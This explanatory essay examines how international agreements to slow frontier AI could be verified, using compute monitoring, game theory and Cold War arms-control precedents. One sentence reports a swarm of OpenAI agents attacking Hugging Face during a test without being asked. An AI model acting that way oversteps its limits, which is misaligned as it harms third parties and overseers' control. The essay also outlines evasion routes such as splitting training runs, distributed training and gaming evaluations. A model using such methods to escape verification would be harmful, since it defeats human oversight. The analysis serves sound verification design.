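# Verifying International AI Agreements: What Must Be Checked, and Against What Baseline

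## What does it mean to verify an agreement on AI?

Verifying an international agreement means judging from evidence whether the states that signed it are complying. Governments have done this for decades with nuclear and chemical weapons, but AI is a newer subject for verification. During 2026, many researchers and company leaders argued that the world may need a way to slow the most advanced AI, and the United States and China began official talks on AI risks. A slowdown across rival states would depend on each government believing that the others had slowed too, and verification is a way to base that belief on evidence rather than trust alone.

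### Agreement, monitoring, verification, enforcement

Suppose two states promise not to train any AI model above a certain size without telling each other first. The agreement is that promise, plus whatever they have settled about how to measure "size" and what counts as "training". Monitoring is each state's collection of evidence about the other, such as satellite pictures of data centres, electricity records, inspectors' notes and logs from the machines. Verification includes monitoring and a judgement on the evidence, which may be that the other side is complying, that it is in breach, or that nobody can tell yet. Enforcement is what a state then does about a breach, such as imposing sanctions or dropping its own restraint.

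Verifying an agreement is different from enforcing it, though the two are easily confused. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee, and cites as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. That is a fair point about banks, but states seldom have a higher authority that can penalize them, and the main consequence of a breach is the other party's response. A state cannot respond to a breach it does not know about, so verification is useful even without a regulator to enforce the agreement.

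The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists three uses for verification: detecting breaches, deterring them, and building confidence by letting a party demonstrate that it complies. Confidence-building matters most to a state that is complying, because without good checks it cannot show that it isn't cheating. The Board also notes that some of the same technology could prevent violations, such as a chip that blocks unapproved work, so one device may serve both verification and enforcement.

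Technical writers borrow two terms from cryptography. The Prover is the party showing that it complies, and the Verifier is the party checking. In a mutual agreement, each state is both. The United States would be the Prover for its own data centres and the Verifier for China's, and China would be the reverse. A state that demands a right of inspection as Verifier will therefore probably have to grant the same right as Prover.

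### How frontier AI is made and used

"Frontier AI" means general-purpose models at least as capable as today's most advanced ones. Each is a neural network, essentially a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. There can be hundreds of billions of these numbers, or more.

Training is the process of finding good values for those numbers, and it requires data, code and chips. In the first stage, the training program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment of a word (a "token"), compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more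 likely.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). For the first stage there is a handy rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

Two of the six operations go into making the prediction and four into working out the correction. Training a model that uses a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American firm Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, but in practice it achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, one H100 would need around 9,500 years to finish the run, while 50,000 wired together in a data centre would need about 70 days. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock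 of them into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same capacity. All of this processing power is called "compute".

Training a model produces a file of weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A copy of the file works as well as the original, so anyone with a copy, the code to run it and enough chips can use the model.

Running a finished model is called inference. It takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a single answer requires little computation, but serving millions of users or running thousands of AI agents at once can occupy a very large number of chips. These are often the same chips used for training. The later stages of training also involve a lot of inference, since the model has to produce attempts before a grader can score them. Busy chips alone are therefore poor evidence of whether a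 data center is training a model or running a finished one.

### Why proposals watch the chips

Verifiers cannot yet reliably tell whether a rival's model is dangerous by inspecting it, though this would be the ideal check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own frontier models, and that interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is not good enough for an outside party to verify them. Data and code are also poor things to track because they are easy to copy and share.

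That leaves compute, and the Board gives several reasons for starting there. Frontier AI depends on it, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. Compute is also physical, and large clusters of chips need buildings, which are easier to monitor than files. Governments can withhold chips, which they cannot do with an algorithm that has already spread. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Finally, very few firms make the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan alone manufactures about 90 percent of them, so a verification system would need the cooperation of fairly few parties.

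Many proposals build on this. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training.

Counting chips gives an upper bound on what a state could compute but provides little evidence of what it did compute. The Board thinks some more detailed facts can be established now or soon, including how much compute goes to training and how much to inference, roughly where the chips are, and whether a developer followed its declared safety tests. It lists human audits, tamper-resistant software records, hardware mechanisms, and whistleblower protections as ways to establish them. It also notes that these checks can be evaded, since smugglers can divert chips and developers can rent capacity in another country.

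Experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to develop hardware mechanisms good enough to use between rival states. The estimates the Board collected range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. In the meantime, the Board advises starting with audit trails and self-reporting.

### Why two states that both want restraint may still race

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraining their AI development and racing ahead. The numbers below are invented and show only how much each side likes each outcome. The American number comes first in each cell.

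| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best, but each does very badly if it holds back alone. Let *p* be the probability Washington assigns to China restraining itself. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint has the higher payoff only when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two thirds. A government that put the chance of Chinese restraint at 60 percent would race, even though it would prefer that nobody did. Beijing faces the same calculation, and also has to worry that Washington will race because of its doubts about China. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Shlomit Wagman (2026) makes the same point in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing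 that restraint is rational only for a side that is confident enough that the other is constrained as well. She thinks a pact could work without trust.

Information can change *p*. Suppose Washington starts at 50 percent and has monitoring that would detect Chinese racing 90 percent of the time, with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm when China is restraining. If the monitoring finds nothing, Bayes' rule raises *p* to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 percent, and restraint becomes the better choice. If the monitoring would detect racing only 30 percent of the time, with the same false alarm rate, finding nothing raises *p* to just 56 percent, and Washington still races. Weak monitoring may be cheap and easy to agree on, but in this example it would not change what either country does.

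Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harsher game, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side's best outcome is to race while the other holds back. If the two 3s in the table were 5s, each side would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Washington would then learn from proof of China's restraint only that it could cheat safely.

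Verification can still help in that game, in a different way. Suppose China is showing restraint and would discover American cheating with probability *d*, early enough to resume its own programme. Discovery reduces the American payoff from cheating from 5 to 2, so cheating yields 5 − 3*d* on average, compared with 4 for staying honest. Honesty is therefore the better choice once *d* exceeds one third. This holds only if discovery comes early enough. If the United States has already built something decisive by the time China notices, its payoff remains 5.

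Whether the two governments prefer mutual restraint depends on the terms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. For such a deal, China's 4 in the top left cell might really be a 1, and no monitoring, however good, would make it sign. Salib proposes that the United States use the threat of throttling to bargain for a mutual deal, in effect making the alternatives worse. Verification addresses doubt about what the other side is doing, but if one side finds the terms unacceptable, the negotiators have to change the terms or the incentives.

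### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had held talks on AI and agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Employees and heads of AI companies had called for more. None of these steps set a verified limit on AI development.

The year's debate took shape in June, when Anthropic called for a coordinated mechanism to pause AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company concluded that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai also interprets the proposal as conditional and collective, and as needing both the United States and China.

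On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the statement asks no company to slow down now. She quoted a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories, and who said that they want to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but do not want a pause.

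*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the statement that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved late on the first day, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave 1,224 a day after publication, and the think tank IFP later put the number above 1,300. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Signatories are still a minority of the workforce. By one early count that Mowshowitz reproduces, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

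Amodei's September essay went further than the statement by arguing that the slowing should begin. He argued this because AI had started to speed up the building of its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. He used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that training halts. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Anthropic committed only to the first step.

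Amodei held that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", partly because it could let China dominate democracies militarily. In the table's terms, he assigns a very low number to restraining alone. Stefan Bauschard quotes this passage in *The Race to What?* (2026). He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last. He adds that a commanding American lead might make Beijing think its chance to act is running out, and so provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to prevent.

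Calls to slow AI development do not show that any developer has slowed. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Later that month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation, listed voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards them, and described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) objected that Amodei now says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require a deal between the two countries.

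Governments have moved more slowly. In late September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's commerce ministry described the two countries' first dialogue on AI. According to Eva Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents relevant to national security. Amodei, speaking at the UN Security Council that week, wanted governments to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems for verifying each other's commitments. President Trump wrote on the day of his summit with Xi Jinping that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is".

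At the summit, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled another AI dialogue for November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported. An incident channel is useful in a crisis, but it carries only what a government chooses to report, and it doesn't limit what either side may build. IFP has recommended that the US use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China.

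A Verifier would have even less to check in the two leaders' public statements on the day of the summit. Roytburg reported that Trump wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice, and that hours later at the White House Xi spoke of keeping the development of AI "always under human control". Neither remark specifies what a country may not build or how to test whether it has kept control of its AI.

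## Why does verification need an agreed baseline?

Verification compares what a state does with what it agreed to do. The baseline for that comparison is the parties' shared understanding, written or unwritten, of what each may do, how to count it and what would be a breach. Without a baseline, two governments can gather plenty of accurate evidence about each other and still be unable to tell whether either is cheating.

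A measurement describes a fact, such as the volume of a missile or the power a data centre draws. To judge whether a state is complying, an observer also needs a rule to compare that fact against. If the two parties have different rules in mind, some facts will satisfy one rule and break the other, and the two governments can reason correctly from the same evidence to opposite conclusions. A more accurate measurement won't resolve this, because they already agree about the measurement.

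Suppose two governments have promised to keep AI "under human control", and both know of a laboratory where AI agents design the next model while an engineer approves each training run. One government may regard the engineer's approval as human control, while the other may think the promise was meant to prevent laboratories like this one.

### A dispute that better measurement could not settle

The United States and the Soviet Union had a disagreement of this kind in the 1970s. Their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Interim Agreement allowed each side to modernize its missiles, but not to convert launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for modern "heavy" ones.

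The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on what made an ICBM "heavy." NTI's *SALT I*, a copy of the Interim Agreement with its side statements, includes one the American delegation made on the day of signature. The delegation regretted the lack of a common definition and said the United States would treat as heavy any ICBM with a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM then in service.

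The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19. Its volume was about 100 cubic metres, against 69 for the SS-11 it replaced, according to *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a Heritage Foundation study critical of SALT. The SS-19 was a heavy missile going into silos for light ones under the American definition, but the Soviet reading was that the two sides had no agreed definition to break.

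The State Department's 1979 compliance report, which appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's declassified hearing *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), concluded that the missile's size did not violate the agreement. The Heritage study quotes the analyst Colin Gray, who similarly said that the Soviets had violated only a "unilateral American understanding" of what a light missile was. A defender and a critic of SALT could therefore agree on the missile's size and on the lack of a rule about it, but disagree about how much that mattered.

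A gap like this can also undo the benefit of good monitoring. In the previous section's example, Washington put the chance of Chinese restraint at 50 percent and needed more than two thirds before it would restrain itself. Its monitoring caught racing 90 percent of the time and had a 10 percent false alarm rate. Now suppose the two governments never agreed on which activities count as racing, and that China, while complying with the deal as it understands it, triggers the American alarm 60 percent of the time. After an alarm, the probability of Chinese restraint is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.45), or 40 percent, so Washington races. Washington would race in six out of ten cases where China believed it was complying, even with sensors that worked perfectly.

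The parties can settle doubtful cases by appealing to an agreement's purpose, or "spirit", only if they wanted the same thing from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and military advantage. It argues that successful agreements have often served several of these at once, with the ABM Treaty as its main example. States with different aims can still keep the same agreement if its terms are clear.

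### What a baseline has to settle

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to leave less to interpretation in the second SALT treaty, signed in 1979. The text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, comes with dozens of "agreed statements" and "common understandings" about individual words. Together these cover definitions, limits, counting rules, opening inventories, exceptions, accepted evidence and updating, all of which an AI agreement would also need to settle.

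The baseline includes agreed definitions. SALT II defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed. (Throw-weight is roughly the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them.) The two sides agreed that the heaviest light ICBM was the SS-19. This gave the United States a clear definition, but only because it accepted the SS-19, which it had complained about, as a light missile. The parties to an AI agreement would have to define a "training run". For example, they would have to decide whether training a finished model for three more months counts as a new run or part of the old one.

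**Limits.** SALT II capped each side's launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981. An AI agreement might cap the FLOP used in a training run or limit what a model can do. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model's offensive cyber capabilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark.

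A numerical limit can still be ambiguous. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the dimensions of missile silos could not grow by more than "10-15 percent". A silo is roughly a cylinder, so making it 15 percent deeper adds 15 percent to its volume, while making it 15 percent wider adds 32 percent, since 1.15² ≈ 1.32. Doing both adds 52 percent. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told Congress that the rule allowed the full increase in only one dimension, but the wording left this unclear. In SALT II, the negotiators limited the increase in volume to 32 percent. The increase was to be measured from the silo's volume in May 1972, or when the silo became operational if that was later, so that nobody could enlarge a silo by 32 percent repeatedly.

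Some Soviet and American missiles carried several warheads that could hit separate targets. Satellite photographs could show a silo but not how many warheads the missile inside it carried. The negotiators therefore agreed to count launchers by type. Once either side had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, except those used only for testing and training. This rule deliberately overcounted, but a Verifier could apply it without looking inside the missiles.

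The same approach could help with AI chips, which may train a model one week and answer users' questions the next. The parties could agree to count any cluster with the size and wiring for large training runs as training capacity, whatever its current use. A state with many such clusters for ordinary services would object, but SALT II suggests a way to accommodate it. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft of the same type as one of its heavy bombers. It kept them out of the count by promising to give them visible differences that showed they could not do a bomber's job. An AI operator might similarly build inference clusters with slow connections between the chips, which an inspector could check.

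The SALT II negotiators attached a list of the launchers and heavy bombers each side had on 1 November 1978. These add up to 2,284 for the United States and 2,504 for the Soviet Union. To reach the 2,250 limit, the Americans would have had to give up 34 and the Soviets 254. Each side could check the starting figures against its own intelligence before any dispute arose.

An AI agreement might bar two states from increasing their compute by more than 10 percent each. If an inspection then found 1.3 million H100-equivalents in one state, its compliance would depend on how many it had started with. Growth from 1.2 million would be about 8 percent, which is within the limit, but growth from 1 million would be 30 percent, which is a breach. The parties would also have to decide whether to count chips that a company rents abroad and chips still in their boxes, as SALT II counted weapons in storage.

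An agreed baseline can include exceptions. Launchers used only for testing and training did not count towards the SALT II totals, but neither side could increase their number by 15 percent or more. The treaty also excluded 177 obsolete American launchers, which the Soviets had asked about in 1975. An AI agreement might exempt medical or safety research, but it would then need to limit the compute available for exempt work. Otherwise a developer could label most of its training as exempt research.

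A baseline includes the evidence that the parties agree to accept. Under both SALT agreements, each side could rely on its "national technical means", meaning its own satellites and other remote sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's, and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. Telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, was the hard case. SALT II allowed a state to encrypt it unless doing so impeded verification. According to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, American officials conceded that deciding when encryption had reached that point was a "judgment call". AI developers encrypt data for good security reasons, so the parties to an AI agreement would have to say in advance which records must stay readable. They would also have to say whether running pointless calculations to disguise a data centre's power use counts as concealment.

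SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM, and treated a missile as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from an existing type's. But the agreed inventory recorded numbers of launchers and bombers, not the weights of missiles, so the parties could still disagree about the weights from which to measure the 5 percent. American experts identified the Soviet SS-25 as a forbidden second new type, while *Time*'s *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that some analysts thought it might qualify under a loophole for missiles sufficiently like an existing one. Decades later, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) describes the SS-25 simply as a violation.

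AI changes faster than missiles did. Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed compute ceiling gradually permits more dangerous models. Baker suggests updating such thresholds as algorithms improve. The parties would also need a way to measure chips designed after the agreement was signed in H100-equivalents. The SALT agreements gave similar work to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides also raised questions about compliance.

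### How the baseline affected compliance disputes

Unlike the SS-19 dispute, another dispute under SALT I could be settled by evidence because both sides agreed on the baseline. In 1973, American intelligence spotted new silos under construction at Soviet missile fields. The Heritage study put the number at about 150 and reported that they had doors and suspension equipment like those of missile silos. Both governments accepted that the Interim Agreement banned new ICBM launchers, so the only question was what the silos were for. The Soviets said they were hardened launch-control centres. As more intelligence came in, the Americans concluded that this was true, and they closed the matter in 1977.

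The ban on concealment was harder to apply because it covered only "deliberate" measures. From 1973, the United States put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over some of its Minuteman missile silos during modernization work. The Soviets objected that this looked like concealment, and the Americans answered that the shelters kept out the weather. In 1977, the Americans objected to a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range, and the Soviets answered that the agreement's provisions did not apply to it.

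Both governments eventually gave way. The Soviets removed the net, and the Americans cut the size of their shelters by almost half, then stopped using them in 1979. SALT II included a better rule, which prohibited shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification, whatever their purpose. A Verifier can tell whether a shelter blocks its view far more easily than it can tell why someone built the shelter.

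The baseline also determined what a government could ask about. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that simply asking the Soviets what they were doing somewhere "would lead to madness". He said a query had to relate in some way to the terms of an existing agreement.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

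The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has a written baseline, but compliance with it is very hard to check. The convention prohibits developing or keeping biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that are not justified by peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. This wording is sensible because medical researchers need dangerous microbes and a fixed list of forbidden ones would soon be out of date. But the same culture in the same fermenter may be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intent, and the convention does not specify how much of each agent is too much.

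In 1991, the convention's members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether compliance could be verified. The group identified 21 possible measures, including satellite surveillance, declarations, interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring by instruments, and assessed each partly on whether it could distinguish prohibited from permitted activity. In its 1993 report, the group concluded that some would be useful "to varying degrees" in increasing confidence that states were complying.

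This encouraged the members to begin negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. They were still divided on several basic issues, including the scope of site visits and export controls, when the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The US government said that the protocol would not improve compliance and would harm American security and commercial interests. Many analysts criticized the decision. The purpose test was therefore only one of the protocol's difficulties and does not explain the collapse on its own.

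The test explains why finding a dangerous microbe proves little. Inspectors would learn more if each state first declared its facilities, the work they did and roughly how much material that work required. Inspectors could then compare the stocks they found with the declared needs. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei has suggested as a first agreement, would face a similar problem, since a model that helps design vaccines may also help design pathogens. Negotiators could make such a ban easier to check by adding requirements that leave evidence, such as testing every large model for dangerous biological knowledge before release.

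### Treaties, declarations and tacit restraint

A baseline does not have to be a treaty. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its short-range ground-launched nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps for the Soviet Union eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin made further pledges for Russia in January 1992. These promises, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, led to the withdrawal of thousands of weapons without a treaty, inspections or an exchange of inventories.

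The initiatives show that states sometimes restrain themselves without verification. They may have worked because neither side risked much. Both still had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so the United States would not have been defenseless if Moscow had kept some artillery shells. In terms of the previous section's table, the loss from being the only side to show restraint would have been much smaller than in the AI example, so Washington could act with less confidence that Moscow would reciprocate.

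Whether an outsider could check the promises depended on how the leaders had worded them. If a state promises to remove all its tactical nuclear weapons from ships, one such weapon on a ship is a breach. Yeltsin also promised to destroy half of Russia's air-launched tactical warheads, but he did not publish how many there were, so no observer could check whether half had been destroyed. American officials later expressed concern that Russia had not kept all its promises. Russia rejected the criticism, and there was no agreed inventory to settle the matter.

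The least formal baseline is tacit restraint, in which each side observes a limit because the other seems to be observing it too. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between enemies, argued that such limits tend to settle on conspicuous lines. During the Korean War, nobody used nuclear weapons, and American bombers generally stayed south of the Yalu River, the border with China. These limits were easier to recognize without discussion than a limit of "a few" weapons or a line 30 kilometres beyond the river would have been. Schelling and his co-author Morton Halperin defined arms control broadly enough to include such behaviour. Egel and Vaynman complain that many analysts quote the definition but don't apply it when they look for historical models.

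| Baseline | What an observer can conclude | How fast states can make it | How easily they can dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | Whether conduct breaks a stated term, if the evidence is good enough | Often years; SALT I took two and a half | Mostly over facts and vague words |
| Political declaration | Whether conduct matches a public promise | Days or weeks | Easily, if it lacks definitions or starting numbers |
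| Tacit restraint | Whether a state has crossed a conspicuous line | No negotiation, but the line may take years to settle | Very easily, since a state can deny that there was a rule |

Tacit restraint works poorly for most limits on AI. No obvious line separates a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP from one twice as large, and a rival cannot see either from abroad. A few possible limits are more obvious, such as never letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons, but an outsider could see a breach of even these only after it happened.

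Sidney Graybeal, Buchheim's predecessor, warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee against relying on unilateral statements. A government that fails to get a term into an agreement can announce its own interpretation and hope that the other side's silence means consent, but as Graybeal put it, "Silence does not mean agreement." He said the American statement on heavy missiles had clearly had no effect.

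Another American statement may have made things worse. The ABM Treaty forbade testing air-defence radars against ballistic missiles "in an ABM mode", but the United States had said it would not object to radars used for safety or measurement at test ranges. When American observers later saw a Soviet air-defence radar apparently tracking missiles, the Soviets answered that the treaty did not limit the use of radars for those purposes. Buchheim noticed that they carefully described their conduct in terms that fitted the American statements but never accepted those statements as binding.

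Governments can also combine formal and informal baselines. The United States never ratified SALT II, but each government said it would keep to the treaty if the other did, according to a history from the Aerospace Corporation (2021). This gave them a treaty's definitions, which remained useful, but only a fragile commitment with the legal weight of a declaration. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation, thought the Soviets had increased their encryption of test data once it became clear that the United States would not ratify. By the time of the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, President Reagan had given Congress four reports on Soviet noncompliance with arms control agreements in three years.

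For AI, a political declaration with precise annexes might be a reasonable first step. Two governments could publish common definitions, a counting method and initial inventories within months, and decide later whether to make the declaration legally binding. It would be easier to abandon than a treaty, but while it lasted each side could tell whether the other was keeping it.

### Can observation come first?

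There is a good case for starting verification before agreeing on a baseline. Governments could start monitoring each other's data centres now, learn what they can reliably detect, and base the rules on that experience. Agreeing on a baseline first might take years, and the technology would keep changing in the meantime.

Arms control history offers a lot of support for this view. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* records that the 1972 accords followed intensive research on verifying agreements without access to the other side's territory. The negotiators could then limit silos and submarines, which satellites could count. Egel and Vaynman add that joint experiments on measuring nuclear tests led both sides to new conclusions about what their instruments could do. The rules also improved with use. SALT II's definition of a heavy missile and its ban on shelters both addressed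 complaints raised under SALT I.

Baker similarly recommends starting with an incomplete verification system for AI whose gaps governments could close quickly if they found the political will. He points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. International inspectors checked research reactors before they checked all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

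These examples show that monitoring can come before a complete baseline, and it probably should, because negotiators who don't know what is observable may write rules that nobody can check. But verification still needed some baseline. The Soviets could complain about the American shelters only because both sides had already promised not to conceal things. Nuclear inspectors compare the material they find with what a state has declared. In both cases the first baseline was crude and improved with experience.

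Observation without any baseline can even do harm. Suppose American satellites find a very large new data centre in Inner Mongolia, and no agreement limits such sites or requires China to declare them. The site could be part of a race towards superintelligence or could serve a growing market for chatbots, and a government that already expects the worst will probably assume the race. If the two countries had agreed only to count their chips in the same way and exchange annual totals, with no limit on either side, American analysts could at least check whether China's declaration included the new site.

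## What would an agreement not to race have to say to be checkable?

A promise not to race concerns motive and speed, which a Verifier cannot observe directly. To make the promise checkable, two states would have to turn it into rules about things a Verifier can observe, such as chips, power use, training records and test results.

The 2026 debate over "pacing" AI is still far from producing terms that could be checked. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer one of the clearer definitions: moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. That is a sensible goal, but a Verifier checking it would have to measure the capability of every model and know when each would have appeared without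 the agreement. Negotiators will probably have to limit something easier to observe and hope that doing so moderates the pace.

### Seven candidate rules

The most discussed candidate is a cap on the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A Verifier would estimate a run's total from how many chips ran, for how long and roughly how hard, rather than observe it directly. It would then compare that estimate with the developer's records.

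A developer could try to escape such a cap by dividing a large run into smaller ones. Scher and colleagues partly deal with this by treating all training after a model's first stage as "post-training", with a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP. But their definitions leave unclear whether repeated post-training runs on the same model add up, so a developer might attempt ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each. Inspectors could block these runs, since every run above 10²² FLOP would need their written approval. A clearer rule would count all the training a set of weights has received. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed secure processor that could keep this count. It would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, and an auditor could add up the receipts back to the model's random initial weights.

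Another option is to cap the processing speed of a cluster of chips, which limits what anyone can compute. An inspector can check this by counting the chips and looking up their speed, without asking what they are for. Scher and colleagues use cluster size to trigger monitoring, and require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Under their definition, chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work together.

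The third condition legally covers a developer who scatters small groups of chips and connects them over slow links. It is harder to check, because an inspector can see a fast cable much more easily than a shared task. This workaround is also getting easier. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which distributed training achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required.

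A halt is simpler to write. It could ban new training runs above a certain size from a certain date, or require operators to switch off their chips. Scher and colleagues keep a shutdown as a fallback for chips whose use inspectors cannot establish. A data centre without power is about the easiest thing in this field to check. But if the halt covers only large training runs, developers can keep refining old models, running small experiments and buying chips, and then restart large runs from a stronger position.

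Some proposals would instead require approval before deployment. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a version in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. The Verifier can see whether a model has been publicly released and whether the auditors approved it. But a company might not count its own internal use as "deployment", and internal use is how a model would speed up AI research. Amodei's proposed legislation would cover internal use by letting the government block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases.

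Westover objects that approval comes too late, because thieves could steal a company's algorithmic discoveries before it deploys anything. He also argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would make contested judgements under pressure to approve. Rival states could repeat the dispute over the SS-19 missile, with each government approving its own models by its own standard.

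Checking a rule that requires evaluations takes less judgement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of requiring future frontier models to undergo specific tests of how much they increase access to weapons of mass destruction. The Verifier would check that the test took place and gave the declared result. A developer could submit a weaker model than the one it uses, or train the model further after the test, so the rule would have to identify the exact weights and say how much further training would require a new test. Even an honest result may not be very informative, since Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged the science of evaluations to be at an early stage.

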